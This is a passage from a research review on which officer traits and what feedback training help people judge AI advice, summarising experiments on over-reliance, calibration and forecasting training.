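More intelligent people may have rejected the bad advice because they could solve the puzzles themselves, which is a simpler explanation than that they were better at spotting bad advice. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents doesn't need to judge the chatbot's reliability to reject its answer of 10 cents. This explanation is harder to rule out because the pooled comparison counts an override as a success only if the person also found the right answer. An officer usually can't deduce whether an enemy brigade will cross a river, so intelligence may help less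 with such advice than it did with these puzzles.

### Actively open-minded thinking

The strongest evidence on AOT comes from *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025). Participants played a doctor and treated as many aliens as they could in 20 minutes. Each alien was a logic puzzle in which symptoms and a set of rules determined the right medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-rate one 20% and a wrong one 20%. A participant's over-reliance was the share of second-rate and wrong recommendations they followed.

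Swaroop and colleagues wanted a quick way to identify over-reliers, so they planted probe questions on which the AI's recommendation was deliberately wrong. In their first experiment, with 147 people, responses to two probe questions sorted participants into the more and less over-reliant halves with 92% accuracy. Adding response times, how often participants followed the AI overall and personality scores did not improve accuracy. The 92% figure may overstate how well the probes predict later behaviour. The researchers describe it as predicting over-reliance on later questions, but their analysis defines over-reliers by their behaviour in the first half of the session, when they also answered the probes.

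The second experiment sorted 526 people by two probe questions and added a seven-question AOT scale. Over-reliers had significantly lower AOT scores. With this sample size, the reported significance level implies a correlation of at least about 0.14, so the link could still be modest. Participants filled in the questionnaire before they treated any aliens, so their experience with the AI cannot have shaped their answers. Such experience could have shaped the answers in Shaw and Nave's study, which measured traits after the task.

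The less over-reliant group was more accurate as well as more sceptical. The AI alone scored about 70%. Among participants who later saw its recommendation at the start of every puzzle, the less over-reliant scored about 9 percentage points higher than the AI and the over-reliers 3 points lower. But the less over-reliant spent 43.5 seconds on each puzzle, while the over-reliers spent 31.0. At those rates, the less over-reliant would solve roughly 22 puzzles correctly in a 20-minute shift and the over-reliers 26. Which group a headquarters would prefer depends on whether a late answer does it more harm than a wrong one.

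AOT may also help people accept right advice. Cau and Spano found that high scorers were more accurate and less under-reliant when an AI helped them predict people's incomes. Together, the two results suggest that high scorers are better at telling right advice from wrong, since they followed less wrong advice in one experiment and rejected less right advice in the other. The evidence would be stronger if the same people showed both effects.

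A third result gives some reason for doubt. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested prompts that make people think critically about an AI's plan for a piece of writing.

In this 2026 experiment, people's AOT scores affected how ready they were to revise their judgments, sometimes at least as much as the prompts did. But people who changed their minds more often were not always more accurate or less over-reliant. A prompt to examine the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance. AOT scales partly measure willingness to change one's mind, which can lead people with AI advice away from a right answer as well as towards one.

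In Study 1, Shaw and Nave measured need for cognitive closure, a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. This is close to the opposite of AOT, which they did not measure. Among people who consulted the chatbot, those with a higher need for closure were more likely to follow it (odds ratio 2.11). The confidence interval runs from 1.05 to 4.25, so the true effect could be negligible.

### Need for cognition

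In Study 1, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not significantly better at rejecting its wrong answers. In the pooled analysis, they were more likely to override wrong answers and get the problem right. These results are compatible because Study 1's margin of error was wide enough to include the pooled estimate. The larger pooled sample may have revealed an effect that Study 1 was too small to detect.

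The link with consulting is uncertain. In Study 2 it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, frequent and occasional users differed significantly in need for cognition, but the test's degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, exceeded 2,000 in a study of 485 people. The analysis therefore seems to have counted each person several times, which makes a result look more certain than it is.

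*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found no link between need for cognition and how often people used AI on a set of tasks. People with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more.

Even where the link exists, consulting an AI less is an advantage only if the AI is poor. In Study 2, people who had no time limit and used the chatbot at least twice got 80.0% of the problems right when its answer was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With a chatbot that is right half the time, this averages 50.2%, slightly below the 51.5% scored by people who used it once or never. If the chatbot had been right 80% of the time, its users would have scored 68.1% at the same rates. This comparison is rough because people chose how much to use the chatbot, but it shows how an experiment with a bad chatbot can make avoiding AI look like good judgment.

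Other research on over-reliance is just as mixed. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments in which people with a high need for cognition made better decisions with AI support and gained more from designs that forced them to think about the advice. But *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found only marginal correlations between over-reliance and personality traits, including need for cognition.

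Swaroop and colleagues found that people who over-relied on AI had a significantly lower need for cognition in their first experiment but not in their second, which had more than three times as many participants. The significance levels imply correlations of roughly 0.17 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second. Cau and Spano found that people with a high need for cognition rated their own abilities more highly but were no more accurate, which would be a drawback when selecting staff for this trait.

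Poor measurement may explain some of the disagreement. Shaw and Nave used five statements to measure need for cognition, and Swaroop and colleagues used four. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used three, including "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much." Short scales tend to be less reliable. A longer questionnaire might give clearer results, but it would still measure how much people say they enjoy thinking, not whether they check an AI's answers.

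### Cognitive reflection and numeracy

Shaw and Nave's experiments cannot show whether the CRT predicts good use of AI advice, because the CRT was the task itself. Participants who had the chatbot answered at most one problem without it, which is too few to measure each person's unaided CRT score.

Yang's *Who resists algorithmic advice?* reports four studies with 2,450 people, in which those with higher CRT scores were more likely to seek advice from an AI than from a human, partly because they expected the AI to be more accurate. This can be reconciled with Shaw and Nave's finding that people who enjoy thinking consult a chatbot less. Yang's participants chose between an AI and a human adviser, whereas Shaw and Nave's chose between asking a chatbot and working alone. A reflective person could reasonably prefer the AI in the first case and their own reasoning in the second.

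This preference might lead a staff officer with a high CRT score to favour the AI system's assessment when the intelligence section disagrees. That would be a good habit if the system were usually more accurate, but it would not help the officer recognise when the intelligence section was right. Yang's result is about which adviser people prefer, not how well they judge a particular piece of advice.

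Numeracy has even less evidence behind it. Neither Shaw and Nave nor Swaroop and colleagues measured it. Numerate people might be better at judging how much a warning means, or they might be more willing to accept whatever an algorithm produces. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment would have to measure separately how they respond to right advice and to wrong advice.

### Trust and confidence

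In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. In Study 2, trust also predicted how often people followed the chatbot, counting right and wrong answers together, but fluid intelligence and need for cognition did not. This suggests that trust mostly affects how readily people accept advice. Choosing staff for low trust would therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, and if the system is usually right, those staff would probably make more mistakes overall.

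The size of the effect is also uncertain, because participants rated their trust after using the chatbot. Relying on it for seven problems might have led someone to report more trust. Swaroop and colleagues note that in earlier research, questionnaires about trust in AI did not predict how much people relied on it.

Confidence in an AI for a particular task may be a better guide to how people use its advice than trust in AI generally. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people planned four events, such as a staff retreat and a camping trip, and could ask to see an AI's plan for each. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. Those more confident in the AI asked for its plan more often and copied it more closely, while those more confident in themselves asked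 for it less often and copied it less closely.

General attitudes and background predicted much less. Participants who thought they were good at planning events asked for advice less, and those who found the AI helpful asked more, but neither opinion predicted how closely they copied the AI's plan. Age, education and employment did not clearly predict either behaviour. People who used AI more often in daily life copied slightly more, with a correlation of 0.16.

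The researchers had also removed an important step from each AI plan to see whether people would notice. In a second study, they removed three steps and randomly chose which of 300 people saw the AI's plans. People who saw the plans included 17.9% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 24.7% for those who worked alone. People with more confidence in themselves included more of the missing steps, but confidence in the AI made no difference. Confidence in an AI may therefore predict who will ask for its advice but not who will notice what it left out.

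These ratings are of limited use for selection because they are so specific. A staff college would have to measure officers' confidence in a system years before they used it, and by then the system might no longer exist.

### Differences that questionnaires miss

People differ in how they use AI, but questionnaires capture little of the difference. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers from 69 countries to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. Participants could look at ChatGPT's verdict on each statement and then its explanation. Six of the ten verdicts were right. A questionnaire measured three styles of decision making: vigilance (gathering information carefully), hypervigilance (deciding in an anxious rush) and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others).

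People who scored high on buckpassing looked at the AI's verdict 33% of the time, compared with 25% for low scorers. This relation was not quite significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI. Buckpassers also reported relying on the AI more and spent less time on its explanations, while vigilant people spent more. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decision-making styles.

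Vigilant people may have gained little from reading the explanations because many of those given for wrong verdicts made a case for the wrong answer. To produce them, the researchers had asked ChatGPT for arguments that people would use to support the false claim. Upsets similarly misled diligent people in Haran and colleagues' football study.

The three styles together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether people looked at the AI's verdict. Adding consistent differences between individuals and between statements raised this to 47%. Some people looked much more often than others, but for most of them the questionnaire did not predict this. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* likewise found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout a session, but personality scores barely predicted it.

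Over-reliance can be stable within a session without being a lasting trait. Swaroop and colleagues expect it to vary with the task and perhaps with the day, and their second experiment shows how much it can depend on the way an AI presents its advice. Among people whom the probe questions had marked as less over-reliant, those who then saw a random mix of displays, with the advice before their own answer, after it or not at all, followed 18% of the wrong recommendations in the second half of the session. Those who saw a more regular arrangement, with the advice usually first, followed 41%. A test done with one AI system may therefore not predict who will use another carefully.

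### How far the forecasting traits carry over

Fluid intelligence carries over best from forecasting to AI advice. It was among the better predictors of forecasting accuracy, and it also predicted who corrected a chatbot's mistakes, although the puzzles used there rewarded problem solving directly. AOT was a weak predictor in the forecasting tournaments. It looks more promising for AI advice, though mainly because of one large experiment. Need for cognition was also a weak predictor of forecasting accuracy, and its record with AI advice is mixed. For the CRT and numeracy, the forecasting results are still the main reason to expect any benefit.

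The traits might not carry over fully, partly because a forecaster has to produce a good estimate, while an officer with AI advice has to decide whether the AI's estimate is better than their own. Knowing more about the subject helps with both tasks. But an excellent forecaster who is too sure of their own judgment will reject correct advice, and a mediocre one who knows their limits may do well by accepting most of a good system's estimates.

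The experiments also gave people far more wrong advice than a useful military system would. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the AI in Mei and colleagues' experiment was wrong on four statements in ten. So much wrong advice makes differences between people easier to detect and more important than they would be in practice. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and that people who score high on some trait override half of its wrong advice while people who score low override a fifth. In every 100 pieces of advice, the high scorers would override 1.5 more of the five wrong ones. If 60% of overrides lead to the right answer, as in the example of the two officers, the high scorers would get 0.9 more answers right, but rejecting one more piece of right advice would cancel that gain.

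## How much does feedback training improve people on average?

In the best experiment on the question, about an hour of training made forecasts 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations more accurate. Feedback also improves how people use AI advice while the feedback continues, but there is much less evidence that the improvement lasts. Some courses that seem to improve calibration mostly teach people to be less confident, which helps only those who were overconfident.

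A course may change an officer's calibration, discrimination or use of AI advice, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others.

### Kinds of feedback

With outcome feedback, people learn whether each answer was right. An officer who predicted that a brigade would cross a river, for example, finds out that it stayed where it was. With performance feedback, people learn how their confidence compared with their accuracy over many answers. They might find that they were 85% confident on average but right only 65% of the time. Instruction teaches a method of judging, such as checking how often similar events have happened before. People can also receive feedback about the subject matter, such as which signs make a crossing more likely.

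Outcome feedback is hard to learn from, because one event is not enough to tell whether 70% was the right forecast. Its effect also depends on how well people think they are doing. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, describe two earlier experiments with opposite results. In one, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who were told their results were no longer overconfident on the next 30 questions, and were if anything slightly underconfident. In the other, outcome feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they believed they were doing well.

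### Knowing your limits and knowing the subject

Stone and Opel's own experiment separated performance feedback from subject knowledge. They showed 100 slides of artworks to 84 students who knew little about art history. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods, such as the Renaissance rather than the Middle Ages. Half the slides were hard to judge, and the rest were easy.

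The researchers then divided the students at random into three groups. In one, each student saw a graph of their own calibration and spent a few minutes with an experimenter, who advised them to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and the third did an unrelated task. All three then judged another 100 slides. The table shows the averages for the hard slides before and after training. Higher discrimination indexes and lower Brier scores are better.

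| Group | Overconfidence (points) | Discrimination index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.293 → 0.259 |
| Art history lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.287 → 0.233 |
| No training | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination and raised the share of correct answers on the hard slides from 57% to 71%, but it did not reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides, it increased overconfidence from 4 to 11 points, as the students overestimated how much they had learned.

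Students who received performance feedback became less overconfident mainly by avoiding answers near 0% and 100%. Most of their answers afterwards were between 30% and 70%. Before training, all three groups did worse on the hard slides than the Brier score of 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. After training, students who received performance feedback scored close to 0.25, but only those who had the lecture did better than 0.25. The lecture was the only training that improved the Brier score significantly more than no training did.

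If the same holds for staff work, showing officers their confidence scores will make their stated probabilities better calibrated, but it won't help them spot a wrong assessment. To do that, they would need to know more about the subject, and probably about the conditions in which the AI system tends to fail.

### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, studied people much more like military staff. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts, most of them civilians, took a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. It gave them outcome and performance feedback on a series of quizzes and taught them techniques for checking their confidence.

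In one technique, the analyst imagines choosing between two bets with the same prize. The first pays if their answer is right, and the second pays with a probability equal to their stated confidence. An analyst who states 80% confidence but prefers the second bet is less than 80% sure and should lower the figure. In another technique, a "premortem", the analyst assumes the answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

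Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. For some questions, they gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were far too narrow before the course and much better calibrated after it. Other questions were true/false statements. The analysts were already underconfident about these before the course, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy on these questions was 80% before the course and 76% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

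The course therefore seems to have lowered analysts' confidence generally, whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Someone who had become better at judging their own certainty should have grown more confident about the true/false questions. If a single skill had improved, analysts who improved more on the ranges should also have improved more on the true/false questions, but Kelly and Mandel found no such correlation. They attribute the general drop in confidence to the course materials, which warn mostly about overconfidence and tell people to start with very wide ranges.

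The experiment had no control group, so part of the change could have come from taking the test a second time. It does show the danger of giving everyone the same course without first checking whether they are overconfident or underconfident. Kelly and Mandel cite an earlier analysis of over 2,000 intelligence forecasts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. A course that lowers confidence would harm people like them.

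Lower confidence could also lead an officer to defer more to an AI system, whether it is right or wrong, if the officer learns nothing about the system's errors. Kelly and Mandel did not test this, since their analysts had no AI advice.

### A short course in forecasting

The strongest evidence that training improves accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that ran through all four years of the project's forecasting tournament. Each year, volunteers chose from 100 to 150 questions on subjects such as missile tests and no-fly zones. The researchers randomly assigned them to take either a course of less than an hour or no course.

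Every version of the course taught people to start from a comparison class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the American intelligence assessment before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which stated with high confidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. By their count, about 13% of the world's countries had such weapons, as did 3 of the 18 countries in the Middle East (17%). An analyst who started from 17% would have needed strong evidence to become nearly certain.

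Trainees also learned to average independent estimates, use statistical models, revise their forecasts when new evidence arrived and watch for common biases. From the third year, they learned some political science as well, such as how to work out what the most powerful people in a dispute want.

| Year | Brier score without the course | Brier score with the course | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
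| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

These Brier scores are on the 0-to-2 scale. The first-year range comes from two versions of the course. One taught reasoning about probability, and the other taught people to challenge assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as the intelligence agencies' own training did. Both worked equally well. Either both methods are good, or part of the gain came from something they shared, such as warnings about bias.

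Trained forecasters were ahead at the start of each nine-month season and still ahead at the end. Extra effort did not explain their advantage, since in the fourth year they spent 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing explanations, compared with 4.1 hours for the others. The analysis left out anyone who forecast on 30 questions or fewer in a year, so if the course changed who persisted, the groups were no longer strictly comparable.

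All the forecasters, trained or not, could see their own score and their rank within their group, so the experiment measures what instruction adds to feedback, not what feedback achieves alone. Comparing returning forecasters with newcomers gives some indication of the effect of a year of practice with a scoreboard. In the second year, untrained veterans and untrained newcomers both averaged 0.39. In the third, the veterans did slightly worse, at 0.36 against 0.33. This comparison is unfair to the veterans, because the project had moved its best forecasters into elite teams, and some of the third-year newcomers came from rival teams in the same tournament. Still, it gives little reason to think that experience and a scoreboard are enough to improve accuracy.

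Practice within a season was more closely related to accuracy. Chang and colleagues measured it by the number of forecasts a person made on each question. Trained forecasters made more than untrained ones every year, with the widest gap in the third (4.27 against 1.90). In the first three years, people who revised more were also more accurate. The extra revision accounted for about a fifth of the course's benefit in the first and third years. The analysis supports this effect in only those two years, although Chang and colleagues say in their discussion that it occurred in three.

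In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were the most accurate. That may be because the method improves accuracy, or because people used it on questions where good comparisons were easy to find.

Shorter training may also help. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Using the harder version of the app for less than 30 minutes, without an instructor, modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the effect was small. However, two larger experiments in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve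 Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no benefit from automated performance feedback.

### Payment and feedback with a chatbot

None of that training involved AI advice. Shaw and Nave's third experiment used the same kind of puzzles and chatbot as before, but 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received neither the payment nor the feedback.

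| | Neither | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved with no chatbot available | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles where people consulted the chatbot. Both rates improved, so participants did not just become more suspicious of it. On the measures used for officers A and B, discrimination (d′) rose from about 0.31 to 1.22, nearly as high as officer B's. Readiness to accept advice fell only slightly, with c going from −1.00 to −0.81.

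Everyone attempted one puzzle without the chatbot. Payment and feedback raised the success rate on that puzzle by 22 points (last row of the table), more than on the puzzles where the chatbot was available. Some of the extra overriding may therefore come from better puzzle-solving rather than better judgment of the chatbot, as may also be the case among the more intelligent participants.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, because participants got both or neither. Payment may have made them try harder, and feedback may have taught them that the puzzles had tempting wrong answers or that the chatbot often made mistakes. Separating the two would take two more groups, one with payment alone and one with feedback alone. The distinction matters to a military because it can give officers feedback in an exercise but can't pay them for each good decision.

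Even with payment and feedback, wrong advice still hurt performance a lot. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with payment and feedback solved 84.8% of the puzzles when it was right and 40.6% when it was wrong, a gap of 44 points. Without payment and feedback, the gap was 50 points. Some gap is unavoidable, since right advice helps anyone who is stuck. But 40.6% is well below the 64.2% that participants in the same condition solved without the chatbot, although frequent users may have been weaker at the puzzles to start with.

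On puzzles with the chatbot available, participants were 82% confident on average, and just as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. Payment and feedback did not significantly change their confidence. Their overconfidence shrank because they got more answers right, the reverse of what happened to Stone and Opel's students.

### What feedback does without payment

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* isolate the effect of feedback. In one of them, students discussed five science and logic questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI tried to talk every student out of a correct answer. Students had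 been 95% confident in that answer on average. The table shows how often the AI succeeded.

| The AI's record in the first four conversations | Students with feedback | Students without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students learned within four conversations whether the AI was reliable, and those whose AI had been wrong were much harder to mislead. But those whose AI had been right learned to trust it, and when it was then wrong, they gave up a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 38% for students who had no feedback.

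An earlier experiment in the series, with 123 students, directly tested whether students could tell when the AI was right. After each student had completed four conversations with feedback, the AI argued against their answer to a question they were unsure about. It persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. Students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after it.

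Students could tell true claims from false ones to some extent when they had firm views on a question. In their first conversation, before any feedback, the AI changed their minds 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong. As with the art slides, knowing something about the subject may improve discrimination more than learning one's score does.

Feedback on an AI's record therefore helps an officer set the right overall level of trust in it. This is useful when a system has an exaggerated reputation, or when a new version is better than the last. The same feedback can mislead the officer when a system is right for months and then fails in a new situation, or when an enemy has learned to deceive it.

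### Improvement during feedback and lasting skill

These experiments measured reliance during the feedback or minutes after it, and so did *Learning to Trust*, in which participants improved over 50 rounds with an AI. People who improve in these studies may be concentrating harder or have got used to one chatbot and one kind of question. A staff college needs the improvement to last once nobody is marking the officers' answers. Testing for that would mean training some officers and not others, waiting several weeks, and then giving both groups new advice without telling them which of it was right.

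Courses about AI are a common alternative to practice with feedback. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults played the part of a language model being trained. They later rated their knowledge of AI at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for a control group, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. But people who feel better informed about AI can still follow its wrong advice just as often.

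A trial with doctors gives reason to doubt that such courses are enough. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians took a 20-hour course and then worked on six invented cases, with ChatGPT available if they wanted it. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output (Akhtar, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received some suggestions containing serious errors.

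AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases, and that doctors who received them averaged 73.3% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for those who got error-free suggestions. If the other three cases were unaffected, accuracy on the flawed ones fell by about 23 points. The trial shows that doctors could still be misled after 20 hours of instruction. The course may still have helped, since untrained doctors might have done even worse.

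### The gains in standard deviations

To make the main results comparable, the table gives them in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and test statistics. A gain of 0.5 standard deviations would take an average person past about 69% of the untrained group, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Training | What changed | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback (Stone and Opel) | Less overconfidence on hard slides | 0.55 |
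| Art history lecture (Stone and Opel) | Better discrimination on hard slides | 1.07 |
| Calibration course (Kelly and Mandel) | Better-calibrated ranges | 1.05 |
| Calibration course (Kelly and Mandel) | More underconfidence on true/false questions | 0.37 (worse) |
| Forecasting course (Chang and colleagues) | More accurate forecasts, years 1 to 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | More wrong advice overridden | 0.6 |
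| Payment and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | More right advice followed | 0.3 |

These effect sizes use different units, so they are less comparable than they look. Chang and colleagues' figure measures the gain against how much forecasters' accuracy varied from person to person. The figures for the art students and the analysts measure it against how much people's changes between two tests varied, which is often a smaller amount and so makes the gain look bigger. For example, if analysts' scores before and after the course had a correlation of 0.7, their 1.05 would be about 0.8 on the scale used for the forecasters. The chatbot figures come from a standard formula for converting percentages and are rougher still.

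The largest gains are also on the narrowest tasks. Anyone can improve a 90% range by making it wider, and a half-hour lecture can teach a lot to students who have never studied art. Trainees in the forecasting course had a harder task, because they faced a hundred or more unfamiliar questions over nine months. The course's gain of 0.3 to 0.6 is the most useful estimate for comparing training with selection, because the experiment had random assignment and months of follow-up, and it measured accuracy in the same units that a selection test would have to predict.

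## Does training narrow the gaps between individuals?

Training mostly does not narrow the gaps between individuals, as far as the experiments show. People who score high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) or on ability tests stay ahead after practice and feedback, by about the same margin. But most of the experiments were too small to rule out a modest change, and when weak performers seem to catch up, luck can explain much of the apparent improvement.

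An average gain does not show who improved. Suppose four officers take a test of how well they use AI advice, then a course, then the test again. The table shows three possible results, with scores out of 100.

| Officer | Before | After, if all gain equally | After, if the weak gain most | After, if the strong gain most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| D | 60 | 70 | 72 | 68 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 78 | 82 |
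| F | 80 | 90 | 84 | 96 |
| Average | 65 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Gap between C and F | 30 | 30 | 18 | 42 |

In all three cases the average rises by 10 points and the officers stay in the same order, but the value of selection after the course depends on how the gains are distributed. Before the course, a staff that posted only E and F would score 10 points higher than one that posted all four. Afterwards, the advantage is still 10 points if everyone gained equally, but it falls to 6 if the weaker officers gained most and rises to 14 if the stronger officers did.

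All three results are plausible. Weaker performers may gain most from a course that teaches what stronger performers already know. But if ability helps people learn, the stronger performers may gain most. Chang and colleagues cite research in which people with higher cognitive ability learned almost every kind of job knowledge faster.

### The test for an interaction

To tell these patterns apart, researchers test for an interaction between trait and training, which means that the effect of training depends on the trait. The usual model is:

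accuracy = a + b × trait + c × training + d × (trait × training)

The training variable is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for those who did not. Each extra unit of the trait adds b points of accuracy for an untrained person and b + d points for a trained one. Before training, each officer in the table scores 10 points above the previous one, so b is 10. The value of d is 0 if all officers gain equally from training, −4 if the weaker officers gain most, and +4 if the stronger officers gain most.

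Detecting an interaction, where training helps some people more than others, takes a much larger sample than detecting an average gain. Suppose half of the participants take a course that improves accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations on average. With a single test afterwards, about 125 participants give an 80% chance of detecting that gain. If the gain is 0.625 standard deviations for people in the lower half on some trait and 0.375 for those in the upper half, detecting the difference takes about 2,000 participants. The difference is half as large as the average gain, and its margin of error is twice as wide because it compares four small groups instead of two large ones. Each of these factors quadruples the required sample. Testing people before and after the course reduces the numbers, but detecting the interaction still takes far more people than detecting the average gain.

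### When low scorers only seem to catch up

A test score reflects both skill and luck. People who do badly on one test have usually had worse luck than average. That bad luck is unlikely to repeat, so they tend to do better on the next test even if they have learned nothing. People who did very well tend to score lower the next time for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

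Regression to the mean can make a large part of a gap seem to close without any training. Himmelstein and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.4 between volunteers' forecasting accuracy in the two halves of a season. A volunteer who scored one standard deviation below average in the first half would be expected to score only about 0.4 standard deviations below average in the second, and would seem to have made up 60% of the gap. Evaluators could easily mistake this change for the effect of a course given between the two halves.

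A control group guards against this mistake, because untrained low scorers regress toward the mean by the same amount. Sorting people by a separate measure, such as a questionnaire, also helps, because luck on the first test then doesn't affect who counts as weak.

*How to undo biased self-assessments* (Krajč, Ortmann and Ryvkin, 2009) reports two experiments in which feedback and other information helped people judge their own performance. In both, the least skilled people's self-assessments improved the most. That may be real learning, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern if the researchers identified the unskilled by their results on the same tasks.

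An experiment on AI advice shows the problem more clearly. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with four answer choices. Participants answered each question alone, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. There were two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each set. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right.

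Between the two sets, everyone answered four more questions. For about half the participants, these were a tutorial that showed the correct answers and explained any mistakes they made. The AI was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also showed them the AI's mistakes.

The 101 people who overestimated their score on the first set relied on the AI too little. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had estimated their score correctly. They also got fewer questions right, 45% compared with 61%. People who underestimated their score did best, with 72%.

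The next table shows what happened to the people who had the tutorial and had misjudged their score on the first set.

| | 37 underestimators, before → after | 50 overestimators, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Right advice accepted after a wrong first answer | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Right first answer kept against wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

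He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial may have helped the overestimators and harmed the underestimators, though the overestimators' gains fell short of the study's strict threshold for significance. They suggest that underestimators who learned how good they were may have started to feel superior to the AI or been put off by its mistakes. *To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later study of a training exercise in which people looked for an AI's faults, also warns that starting with an AI's weaknesses can leave a bad first impression and lead people to use it too little.

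However, luck could have produced much of this pattern without any tutorial. If someone has a 57% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone makes their score on six questions vary with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, roughly the whole spread of scores on the first set. Someone who had a lucky run was likely to score higher than they had guessed and be counted as an underestimator. On the next six questions, both groups' scores would move towards the overall average of about 57%, and the underestimators' fall from 73% to 55% is close to what luck alone would produce.

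Comparing the underestimators who had the tutorial with those who did not would test this. The experiment included both, but He and colleagues compared each group only with its own earlier scores. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy in the second set. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped one group and harmed the other, and that these effects cancelled out, but it may have had little effect on either.

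The tutorial seemed to make people better at judging themselves. Their average error in estimating their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. But this analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. Those people could only have got worse, so leaving them out made an improvement likely even if the tutorial had no effect.

### Open-mindedness and calibration feedback

Martin and Mandel ran the two largest experiments on whether open-minded people gain more from feedback, with 610 and 871 participants. In each round, people chose which of two cities had the larger population and stated their confidence. A control group received no feedback. One group received outcome feedback, including their percentage correct after each block of questions. Another group received outcome feedback and performance feedback, which gave them a score for each answer and, after each block,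 a report of how overconfident or underconfident they had been. Scores used a version of the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises people heavily for being confident and wrong.

Neither kind of feedback improved calibration. People with higher AOT scores were better calibrated overall, but AOT did not predict how much calibration changed from block to block, so open-minded people kept their initial lead. Samples of this size would usually reveal even a correlation of about 0.1 between AOT and improvement. But because the feedback did not work, the experiments cannot show who would gain most from effective feedback.

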